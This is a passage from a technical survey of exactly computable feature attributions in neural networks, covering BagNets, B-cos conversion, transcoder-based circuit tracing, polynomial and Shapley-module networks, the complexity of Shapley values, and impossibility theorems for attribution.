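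The attribution for each patch is its evidence for the class, and computing it needs no backward pass. If several changes to an image are more than one patch width apart, their joint effect on the class score is exactly the sum of their separate effects. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would therefore give more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

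| Network | Patch width | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 87.6% |

Brendel and Bethge show the accuracy of the 9-pixel version only in a plot. For a rough comparison, the ordinary networks that Hesse and colleagues trained reach 79.2% (AlexNet), 90.4% (VGG16) and 92.6% (ResNet-50). The 33-pixel version loses about five points against ResNet-50, which is surprisingly little given that each patch covers about 2% of a standard 224-pixel image. BagNets are also slower, processing 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the feature maps less.

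The patches show how a BagNet gets its answers. It recognises a tench, a large fish, partly by fingers on a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs. It mistakes a cleaver for a green apple because of cucumber slices beside the blade.

The evidence is exact only for whole patches. Within a patch, the network is as nonlinear as any other, and the patches overlap, so a single pixel has no score of its own. The size of the evidence also matters less than the heatmaps suggest. When Brendel and Bethge used a threshold to convert each patch's evidence to 0 or 1, top-5 accuracy fell by only three to four points at some thresholds.

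BagNets cannot use relations between distant parts of an image. For example, if a class depends on whether two coloured marks in opposite corners match, no sum of separate patch scores can represent it, because this is exclusive-or with patches as inputs. ImageNet evidently contains few classes that need such relations. Ordinary networks may not use them much either, since VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, though deeper and more accurate networks showed more of these interactions.

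BagNet heatmaps also did well in deletion tests on ordinary networks. A later section compares deletion tests across architectures. The CoDA and B-cos networks from the previous section came after BagNet and kept an exact sum without restricting the receptive field, but changing one part of the image can alter the contributions of all the other parts.

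## Replacing a trained network with one that is easier to attribute

Most of the restricted networks so far must be trained from scratch, which few organisations can afford for the largest models. Starting with a capable network that is already trained is often cheaper. An engineer can change its layers and then fine-tune it, which means training it further from its existing weights. Or the engineer can leave the network unchanged and train a stand-in that imitates some of its layers and is easier to attribute.

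### Converting image classifiers to B-cos form

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, turn ordinary networks into B-cos networks, in which a neuron's output also depends on how well its input aligns with its weights. The first steps leave the network's function unchanged:

- B-cos networks take six colour channels instead of three. After the usual normalisation, the value for 1 − r is exactly the negative of the value for r. Giving one the weight w/2 and the other −w/2 therefore has the same effect as the old weight w on r alone.
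- The ReLUs stay, because they are compatible with dynamic linearity and the weights have adapted to them.
- The weights keep their original lengths, although B-cos networks trained from scratch scale each weight vector to length 1.

At this point the network is a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. Raising B to 2 and deleting the biases changes what the network computes, so it needs fine-tuning to recover its performance. Arya and colleagues tried making these changes gradually, but making them at once worked about as well. They fine-tuned for 90 epochs on ImageNet.

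The table gives top-1 accuracy for seven of their twelve networks. The third column shows the ordinary network after the same 90 extra epochs. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Network | Original | Original, trained longer | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
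| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT, tiny | 70.3% | 72.1% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT, base | 75.3% | 75.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ViT with convolutions, large | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

Extra training explains much of why five of the twelve converted networks beat the originals, a result that Arya and colleagues emphasise. Ten of the twelve were less accurate than ordinary networks trained equally long. The loss was at most 0.4 points for convolutional networks and reached 2.8 points for the smallest transformer. The ResNet-50 with newer weights lost 3.6 points after conversion, but the ordinary version lost 3.2 points from the same fine-tuning, so most of the drop comes from a training recipe worse than the one that produced the weights.

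Conversion has a clearer advantage over training a B-cos network from scratch. Converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate on average, and they matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch in about a fifth of the epochs. That average speed-up excludes two large transformers that never matched their from-scratch counterparts after conversion, and it doesn't count the training of the original networks.

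Conversion greatly improved localisation. In the grid test with nine photographs, ResNet-18's built-in map placed 21% of its positive attribution on the right photograph before conversion and 87% afterwards, about the same as a B-cos network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning with B = 1 reached only 34%, so most of the gain comes from the pressure to align weights with inputs. With B = 2, keeping the biases limited ResNet-18 to 47% but made almost no difference to the older ResNet-50.

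Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a photograph. They trained the converted model to reproduce the original's image vectors, using ImageNet photographs. Without any training on the labels, the converted model classified ImageNet photographs with 59% accuracy, compared with 60% for the original. It lost more accuracy on tasks that the conversion data did not cover well, falling from 54% to 37% on car models and from 58% to 38% on handwritten digits.

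### Converting language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT, a language model often used to classify text. They deleted the biases and the activation function in the final layers, set B to 1.5, and fine-tuned the result directly on each task. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, but from 94.06% to 89.85% on film reviews. Training the converted model on general text for 20 epochs before fine-tuning raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.75%, but required several times as much training.

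In a deletion test, masking the words that the converted BERT's built-in explanations scored highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 64, 75 and 60 points on the three tasks, compared with 52, 58 and 45 for the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT. Part of this lead comes from the model, since a converted BERT may react more strongly to masking. The lead over the best post-hoc method on the converted BERT was 6, 5 and 15 points. The built-in explanations were also faster to compute, taking 0.08 seconds for 100 film reviews, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest alternative.

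### Transcoders

Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, trains a replacement for a language model's feed-forward layers without changing the model itself. Feed-forward layers are the small dense networks that a transformer applies to the vector at each position, between its attention layers. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so an attribution to a neuron is hard to interpret.

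A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer using many more units than the layer has, and its training penalises activity so that only a few units are active at a time. Researchers call these units features, but they are internal to the network, unlike the input features in earlier sections. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

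Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. If xₗ is the vector that reaches layer l, then

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),  ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖₗaₖ

where aₗ holds the feature activations, JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and E and D are learned matrices. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real layer's output, plus the penalty on active features. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token (a word or part of one), and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, it had 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters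 would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all feed-forward layers. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, 50% is low for a model meant to explain another. Errors compound because each layer's error changes the input to all later layers.

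### Error terms and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues close this gap for a single prompt with a local replacement model. Like Golden, they hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed at the original model's values. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's, so this model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

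Adding an error term makes the stand-in match the original layer exactly on one input, but the match can fail when the input changes. Suppose a layer computes x² and its stand-in computes 2x. At x = 3 the outputs are 9 and 6, so the error term is 3 and the corrected stand-in also gives 9. If x rises to 4, the layer gives 16, but the corrected stand-in gives 8 + 3 = 11 because the error term stays fixed at 3.

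With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's activation before its threshold is a weighted sum of everything that feeds into it. The attribution from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through skip connections and fixed attention. This is Input×Gradient applied between internal features, and the attributions into a feature sum exactly to its value before the threshold. An attribution graph collects them, with the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens as nodes. The full graph can have millions of links, so software removes the least influential ones, and people then group similar features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of that labour with a language model.

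For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. In other cases, the graph leaves out the important step because the attention weights are fixed. When the model picked the right date for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but did not show how the model selected that option.

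### How much of the original a graph covers

Error nodes have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so they represent what the stand-in leaves unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, is more lenient. It measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error nodes.

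On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ more because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, 64% of the influence remains after two steps back and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths, so they lose less. Complete failures can also be missed when scores are averaged. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

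After Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, other researchers extended and measured it:

- *Cross-Layer TopK* changed how the transcoder allocates its active features among layers. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 compared with a fixed number per layer.
- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on the top token for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It used a narrow set of prompts, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 50%.
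- *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy with transcoders in its late layers, but deteriorated when they replaced every layer at all positions.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward layers of an image generator, without error terms, and found the layers that process text easier to reproduce than those that process the image.

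The method's basic design has changed little. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still describes fixing attention and adding error terms as the way to match the original network.

### Which model the explanation describes

A converted B-cos network can replace the original, and its attributions then describe the model that makes the decisions. They do not explain decisions the original has already made. Wang and colleagues checked how often each model classified posts containing the word "black" as toxic. The correct rate was 49.0%. Ordinary BERT's was 52.9%, and the converted model's was 56.9% at B = 1.5 and 73.5% at B = 2.5. An auditor who converted BERT to study this bias would have studied a larger bias than BERT's. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out such differences, since two classifiers that are each right on 76% of images can disagree on up to 48% of them.

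Transcoders address the auditor's problem because they aim to explain the original network. However, their attributions are exact only for the local replacement model, much as a smoothed surrogate's gradient is exact only for the surrogate. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. The layers of a converted network meet this condition, but a transcoder's features meet it only in the replacement model, because the original network computes its answer without them.

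The choice therefore depends on whether a team controls which model is deployed. A team building a classifier can deploy the converted version and accept its loss of accuracy, but a team investigating a model already in use has to study a substitute model and report how much of the computation its error terms contain.

### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

Even if the error terms are small, the replacement might not work in the same way as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same list through different steps.

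Cross-layer transcoders can reproduce a network's activations exactly while misrepresenting how it computes them. Suppose one layer of the original copies a value a to b, and the next layer copies b to c. A cross-layer feature can write a directly to both b and c. This gives zero reconstruction error at both layers for every input, but the graph shows a direct link from a to c that the original lacks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoders replaced deep chains of logical steps with sums of shallow ones.

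Ameisen and colleagues recognise the risk that a replacement network will leave out steps the original performs. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and raises the replacement score, even if the original network does reinforce the concept at each layer and the simplification is therefore wrong.

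Separate transcoders can also recover the wrong parts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a network whose true components are known. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, but the vectors it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. Sparse autoencoders, a related method that reconstructs a layer's output from itself instead of imitating the layer's computation, scored much lower, at 0.465.

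A replacement can stay closer to the original network if it is built from that network's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only the most active neurons and adds small trained corrections. It reports that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons. It also argues for judging a replacement by the output of the whole replacement model and how that model responds to changes, not by reconstruction error alone.

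### What interventions can settle

In an intervention, researchers change a feature inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the example with a, b and c, setting b to zero makes c zero in the original but leaves c unchanged in the stand-in. Comparing the two models' ordinary outputs could not reveal this difference.

In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the approximate size did not, as expected if the model computes them on two separate paths. Across 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

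Some of this agreement follows from the design of the test. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers. The experimenters therefore compute the altered outputs of those layers in advance, hold them fixed and let only later layers respond. Direct links in the graph are then almost certain to pass the test. If the fixed range covered both layers in the example above, suppressing a would lower c as the stand-in predicts, even though the original network sends the value through b. The informative results are the effects on features and outputs beyond the fixed range.

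A broader test gave weaker results. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reproduce the original's output better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects, so output agreement is a poor substitute for testing the mechanism.

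Another useful check is to swap in only some of the stand-in's layers, because later layers in a full replacement can compensate for errors in earlier ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained stand-in layers with an extra objective called a bridging loss. Without this loss, the stand-in's internal vectors still closely matched the target model's, but predictions became much worse when stand-in layers were combined with original layers.

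A successful intervention is evidence about the original network, because the experimenters measure the effect on the original's output, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. It shows that changing the network in a certain direction has a certain effect, but not that the original uses that direction as a unit, since a direction that overlaps several real units could have the same effect. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Fixing the strength and the layers in advance would make the test harder to pass.

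## When attributions can be computed exactly and what they reveal

Circuit tracing makes attributions exact by replacing parts of the original network with a substitute. An engineer who can choose the architecture can instead build the network from functions whose attributions can be computed exactly. Removing the biases makes exact Integrated Gradients possible, but only with a baseline of zero. Polynomial networks make it possible with any baseline, and networks whose parts each take only a few features as input can give exact Shapley values.

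### Polynomial networks

Suppose the output is a polynomial of degree d in the features. Every point on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x has the form x′ + t(x − x′), so each feature is a linear function of t. Differentiating a polynomial lowers its degree by one, so the gradient along the line is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates such a polynomial exactly from a few samples. A rule with m sample points has 2m adjustable numbers, the points' positions and weights. The Gauss–Legendre choice of these numbers gives the exact integral of every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Integrated Gradients therefore needs only d/2 points, rounded up.

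For d = 4, two points are enough. On the interval from 0 to 1 they lie at t = 1/2 ± 1/(2√3), or about 0.211 and 0.789, and each has a weight of 1/2. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁³x₂ − x₂²

at the input (2, 1), where the output is 7, with a zero baseline. At the point (2t, t), the two derivatives are 12t³ and 8t³ − 2t.

| Derivative | At t = 0.211 | At t = 0.789 | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
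| With respect to x₁ | 0.113 | 5.887 | 3 | 2 · 3 = 6 |
| With respect to x₂ | −0.347 | 2.347 | 1 | 1 · 1 = 1 |

The attributions sum to 7, the correct total. Two evenly spaced points, at 0.25 and 0.75, would give attributions of 5.25 and 0.75, which sum to 6. Getting within 0.1% of 7 would take 24 evenly spaced points.

### APEX

Feng and colleagues applied this idea to graph networks in 2026. Their framework, APEX, combines the exact integration rule with PolyGIN, a polynomial version of GIN. GIN is a standard graph network that adds up the vectors of neighbouring nodes and passes the sum through a small dense network. PolyGIN replaces the activation function with z + θz², where θ is learned, and normalisation with a learned scaling factor. Sums and linear layers leave the degree unchanged, and each squaring at most doubles it, so a network with L blocks has degree at most 2ᴸ and needs 2ᴸ⁻¹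 points. The experiments used four blocks, so the degree was at most 16 and the rule needed eight gradient evaluations.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Dataset | GIN | PolyGIN | Training epochs, GIN | Training epochs, PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic graph) | 97.29% ± 0.77 | 96.43% ± 0.71 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
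| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90% ± 1.09 | 89.85% ± 0.81 | 500 | 1,000 |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62% ± 1.19 | 84.34% ± 1.86 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 90.95% ± 0.20 | 90.23% ± 0.17 | 20 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.78% ± 0.40 | 80.98% ± 0.61 | 100 | 800 |

PolyGIN lost 0.7 to 0.9 points on three datasets, and the differences on the other two are well within the variation between runs. It also trained for two to eight times as many epochs on three datasets, so longer training is another drawback of the restriction.

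With eight points, the attributions summed to the correct total up to 32-bit rounding error, but this precision did not make the explanations noticeably more faithful. Feng and colleagues also ran ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points on the same PolyGIN networks, and it did almost as well in tests that remove the highest-scoring nodes or keep only those nodes. Exact integration therefore mainly saves computation, because it needs 8 gradient evaluations instead of 50. Several other explanation methods did worse on PolyGIN than on the ordinary network.

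The saving disappears in deep networks, because the number of points doubles with each block. Ten blocks would need 512 points, more than the 20 to 300 that Integrated Gradients usually needs. Repeated squaring also produces very large numbers. For example, squaring 10 four times gives 10¹⁶. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the learned scaling helps but does not guarantee stability in deep networks.

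The guarantee covers the class score before softmax, and it doesn't apply to networks that use ReLU or attention. Feng and colleagues also exclude batch normalisation, but after training it only scales and shifts its input by fixed amounts, so it would not raise the degree.

The restriction also affects which graphs the network can tell apart. The Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a common standard of comparison, repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Feng and colleagues prove that PolyGIN, like other networks of its type, cannot separate two graphs that the test cannot. PolyGIN matches the test only if no layer gives two different neighbourhoods the same vector. The new activation function can cause this to happen, since z + θz² is zero both at z = 0 and at z = −1/θ. Keeping θ small enough for the range of values in the layer prevents it.

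### Networks of Shapley modules

Exact Shapley values usually require the output for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, avoid this by building networks, which they call ShapNets, from modules that each receive only a few features, usually two to four. A module with two inputs and the baseline (r₁, r₂) computes

φ₁ = ½[f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] + ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)]

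and the corresponding value φ₂. This requires f at four points, so the module takes about four times as much computation as f alone.

A shallow ShapNet adds up the Shapley values from all its modules. Shapley values satisfy the linearity axiom, so the result is exact for the whole network. For example, suppose one module computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₂x₃. With the input (2, 3, 1) and a zero baseline, the first module assigns 3 to each of its features and the second assigns 1.5 to each. The totals are 3, 4.5 and 1.5, which sum to the output of 9. With 100 features and a module for every pair, the network evaluates small functions 19,800 times, whereas the general formula would need 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations of the whole network.

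A shallow ShapNet with two-input modules divides each pair's joint contribution between its two features. It is an additive model with pairwise terms, so it cannot represent three-way interactions. Deep ShapNets can, because the Shapley values from one layer become the inputs of the next and the pairing changes from layer to layer. With eight features, three layers are enough to connect every feature to every other. Wang and colleagues report that Deep ShapNets perform comparably to other deep models.

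Deep ShapNets, however, are not guaranteed to give exact Shapley values. Wang and colleagues prove only that their scores sum to the output and that a feature at its baseline gets zero. For example, a first layer could split x₁x₂ equally between positions 1 and 2 and pass x₃ on unchanged, and a second layer could then multiply positions 1 and 3 and ignore position 2. This network computes x₁x₂x₃/2, which is 4 at the input (2, 2, 2). Its built-in scores are 2, 0 and 2, but the true Shapley values are 4/3 each because the three features play identical roles.

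### The complexity of exact Shapley values

Whether exact Shapley values are feasible for a model also depends on how we define a missing feature. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares interventional Shapley values with the two versions from the first section, baseline values and conditional values (averages over matching cases). Interventional values average the model's output over random replacements for the missing features, drawn from a data distribution regardless of which features are present.

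The analysis covers three assumptions about the input distribution. The features may be independent, the distribution may be given by a finite dataset, or it may follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature's value.

In the table, "polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard and co-NP-hard problems have no polynomial algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. #P-hard problems, which involve counting solutions, are at least as hard.

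| Model | Baseline values | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial under all three assumptions | Polynomial for independent features, NP-hard for a dataset, #P-hard for a hidden Markov model |
| Trees that classify by vote | NP-hard | NP-hard or #P-hard under all three assumptions | NP-hard or #P-hard under all three assumptions |
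| Networks with sigmoid activations | No polynomial algorithm unless P = co-NP | NP-hard even for independent features | NP-hard even for independent features |
| Recurrent ReLU networks | co-NP-hard | NP-hard even for independent features | NP-hard even for independent features |

Shapley values are easy to compute for a sum of trees because they are the sums of the individual trees' values. This no longer holds when the trees vote. Marzouk and colleagues show this by encoding a logic puzzle with m conditions as a vote. One tree checks each condition, and m − 1 further trees always vote no, so the majority is yes only if all the conditions hold together. Every checking tree also requires the same extra feature to be on. That feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether a solution exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

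Shapley values are hard to compute exactly even for a neural network that only imitates a weighted vote. Suppose three inputs have weights 3, 3 and 1, and the output is 1 when the weights of the active inputs add up to at least some threshold. With a threshold of 6, the third input never makes a difference, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With a threshold of 4, any two inputs are enough, so each value is 1/3. Marzouk and colleagues show that a sigmoid network can imitate such votes closely enough for its Shapley values to reveal which inputs never matter. With many inputs, determining whether a given input ever matters is known to be hard.

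Completeness can also make exact attributions hard to compute. If a classifier outputs 0 or 1 and all inputs are equally likely, the interventional values sum to f(x) minus the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts. A fast way to compute the values would therefore also be a fast way to check whether the classifier accepts any input, which is NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks.

### Narrow networks

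Some models that are more expressive than trees still allow exact Shapley values. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study tensor trains, which compute the output as a chain of matrix products

f(x) = G₁(x₁)·G₂(x₂)·…·Gₙ(xₙ)

where the value of feature j selects the matrix Gⱼ(xⱼ). The case of a fixed baseline shows why this form helps. Expanding the product of the factors Gⱼ(x′ⱼ) + z·Gⱼ(xⱼ) gives a polynomial in z, and its coefficient of zˢ is the sum of the outputs over all sets of s features. The Shapley formula gives all sets of the same size the same weight, so these n + 1 coefficients replace 2ⁿ separate outputs.

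For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) with a baseline of 1 for each feature, the first two factors give

(1 + 2z)(1 + 3z) = 1 + 5z + 6z²

Changing x₃ from 1 to 4 multiplies each of these terms by 3. The Shapley weights for sets of size 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so x₃ gets 3·(1/3 + 5/6 + 2) = 9.5. The same calculation gives 5.5 for x₁ and 8 for x₂, and the three sum to 23, the correct total.

The proof in the tensor-train paper covers interventional values and shows that the work can be split among parallel processors so that the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The result extends to decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks.

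Marzouk and colleagues then use tensor trains to study binarised networks, in which every weight and activation is −1 or +1. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute even if the number of layers is fixed, but take polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed. If there is also a limit on how many inputs must agree before a neuron switches on, the computation is efficient even for very large networks. An engineer who wants exact Shapley values from a binarised network would therefore do better to limit its width than its depth. The theorem covers only running time, however, and a narrow network may be less accurate.

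These hardness results describe the worst case, and exact attributions can still be practical to compute for small networks without restricting their architecture. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm for general architectures that can compute both exact Shapley values and guaranteed bounds on them. Computing the exact values took 25 seconds for a fully connected ReLU network trained on the Mushroom dataset.

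### The impossibility theorems

Even an exact attribution can fail to answer the user's question. People often use attributions to find out whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's score, or whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about how the model's output changes when one feature changes a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attributions cannot answer such questions reliably for a broad class of models.

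Linearity here means that if f is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution equals that of its own function taken alone. Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values satisfy both conditions. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The baseline, or part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The class contains models that follow any behaviour of interest within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

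The proof uses the freedom to change a model far from the input. Take one feature, the input x = 1 and a baseline of 0, and consider two networks:

f₀(x) = ReLU(x)
f₁(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8)

Both f₀ and f₁ output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both attributions must be 1 by completeness. But near the input, f₀ has a slope of 1 and f₁ has a slope of −1, so an attribution of 1 doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. We can pair any behaviour near the input with any attribution by adjusting the function near the baseline. The argument extends to many features because, by linearity, adding functions of the other features to such a function doesn't change the original feature's attribution.

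Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "falling" with probability h. The user is right about f₁ with probability h and about f₀ with probability 1 − h. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin. No rule for interpreting the attributions can guarantee a higher sum over the whole class of models.

The same problem affects attributions of zero. The function x − x² is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x gets an attribution of zero at x = 1, although the slope there is −1. In general, a Shapley value close to zero does not show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that relied on such values to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival in the trial.

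### Classes that escape the theorem

Linear models are an exception because their attributions can be used to predict the effect of any change to the input. A feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance gives the weight.

In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline can show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Each feature's attribution equals its value times its gradient at the input, so a user can recover the gradient whenever the value isn't zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly identifies which features matter for sufficiently small changes. Larger changes may move the input into a region with a different gradient.

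Integrated Gradients can show the direction of a feature's effect when the network's output can only rise or only fall as that feature increases. The method averages the slope along a line from a baseline to the input. Because the slope never changes sign, any non-zero average has the right sign. The network may still be flat at the input, so the attribution doesn't show whether a small change to the feature would affect the output.

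This limitation also applies to additive networks, because f₀ and f₁ are already additive functions of one feature. The attribution gives only the difference between the values of the feature's curve at two points. But the restricted architecture lets a user plot the whole curve and see whether it rises or falls at the input, which the attribution scores don't show.

The same limitation applies to polynomial networks, although they can't represent the exact functions in the proof. The functions x and 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1. One Gauss–Legendre point gives the exact attribution for both functions, but the two attributions are equal, so they can't distinguish the functions. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof also works when there is a limit on how steep the network can be, as in some methods for making networks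 robust.

### How often attributions mislead

The theorem requires only one misleading pair of models, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over the simple functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is a standard normal random number. With n = 2 and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is the case for about 30% of the functions. In their general result, the share is between 25% and 50%.

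They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each of 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with the attributions. Integrated Gradients and estimated Shapley values were almost always close to random guessing at predicting both the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Simple local methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

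The direction test may understate how informative the attributions are. Bilodeau and colleagues took a higher attribution to mean that raising the feature raises the output. But an attribution's sign also depends on which side of the baseline the feature lies. In a linear model with a weight of 2, a feature at −1 gets an attribution of −2 from a zero baseline, although raising it would raise the output. The tabular features were rescaled to average zero, so many values lay below the zero baseline. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids this sign reversal and generally gave better results. The reversal cannot explain the poor results of Integrated Gradients on images, where zero is the lowest pixel value.

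Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm if the model ignores the feature, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

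1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Attributions can still help choose which features to test first, though the experiments suggest that the gradient is often a better guide than a complete attribution.

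### Weights on features without a signal

In a linear model, the attributions are exact and predict the effect of any change to a feature, but they can mislead a user who wants to know which features contain the information in the data. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example that has the same structure as the earlier one of an object and its background. The first feature is the signal plus noise, x₁ = y + ε, the second is the noise alone, x₂ = ε, and the model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly.

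If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the contributions are 2.5 and −2. If the noise is −1 instead, the input is (−0.5, −1) and the contributions are −0.5 and 1. The signal is 0.5 in both cases, but both contributions change sign.

The noise also determines the direction of the weights. If the second feature were 2ε, the best weights would be 1 and −0.5, although the signal would still appear only in the first feature. Kindermans and colleagues therefore distinguish the filter (the weights that extract the signal) from the pattern (how the signal appears in the data). One can estimate the pattern from each feature's covariance with the output. Here it is (1, 0) if the noise is independent of the signal. Their method, PatternAttribution, multiplies the weights by the estimated signal instead of the whole input, so it assigns 0.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second in both cases.

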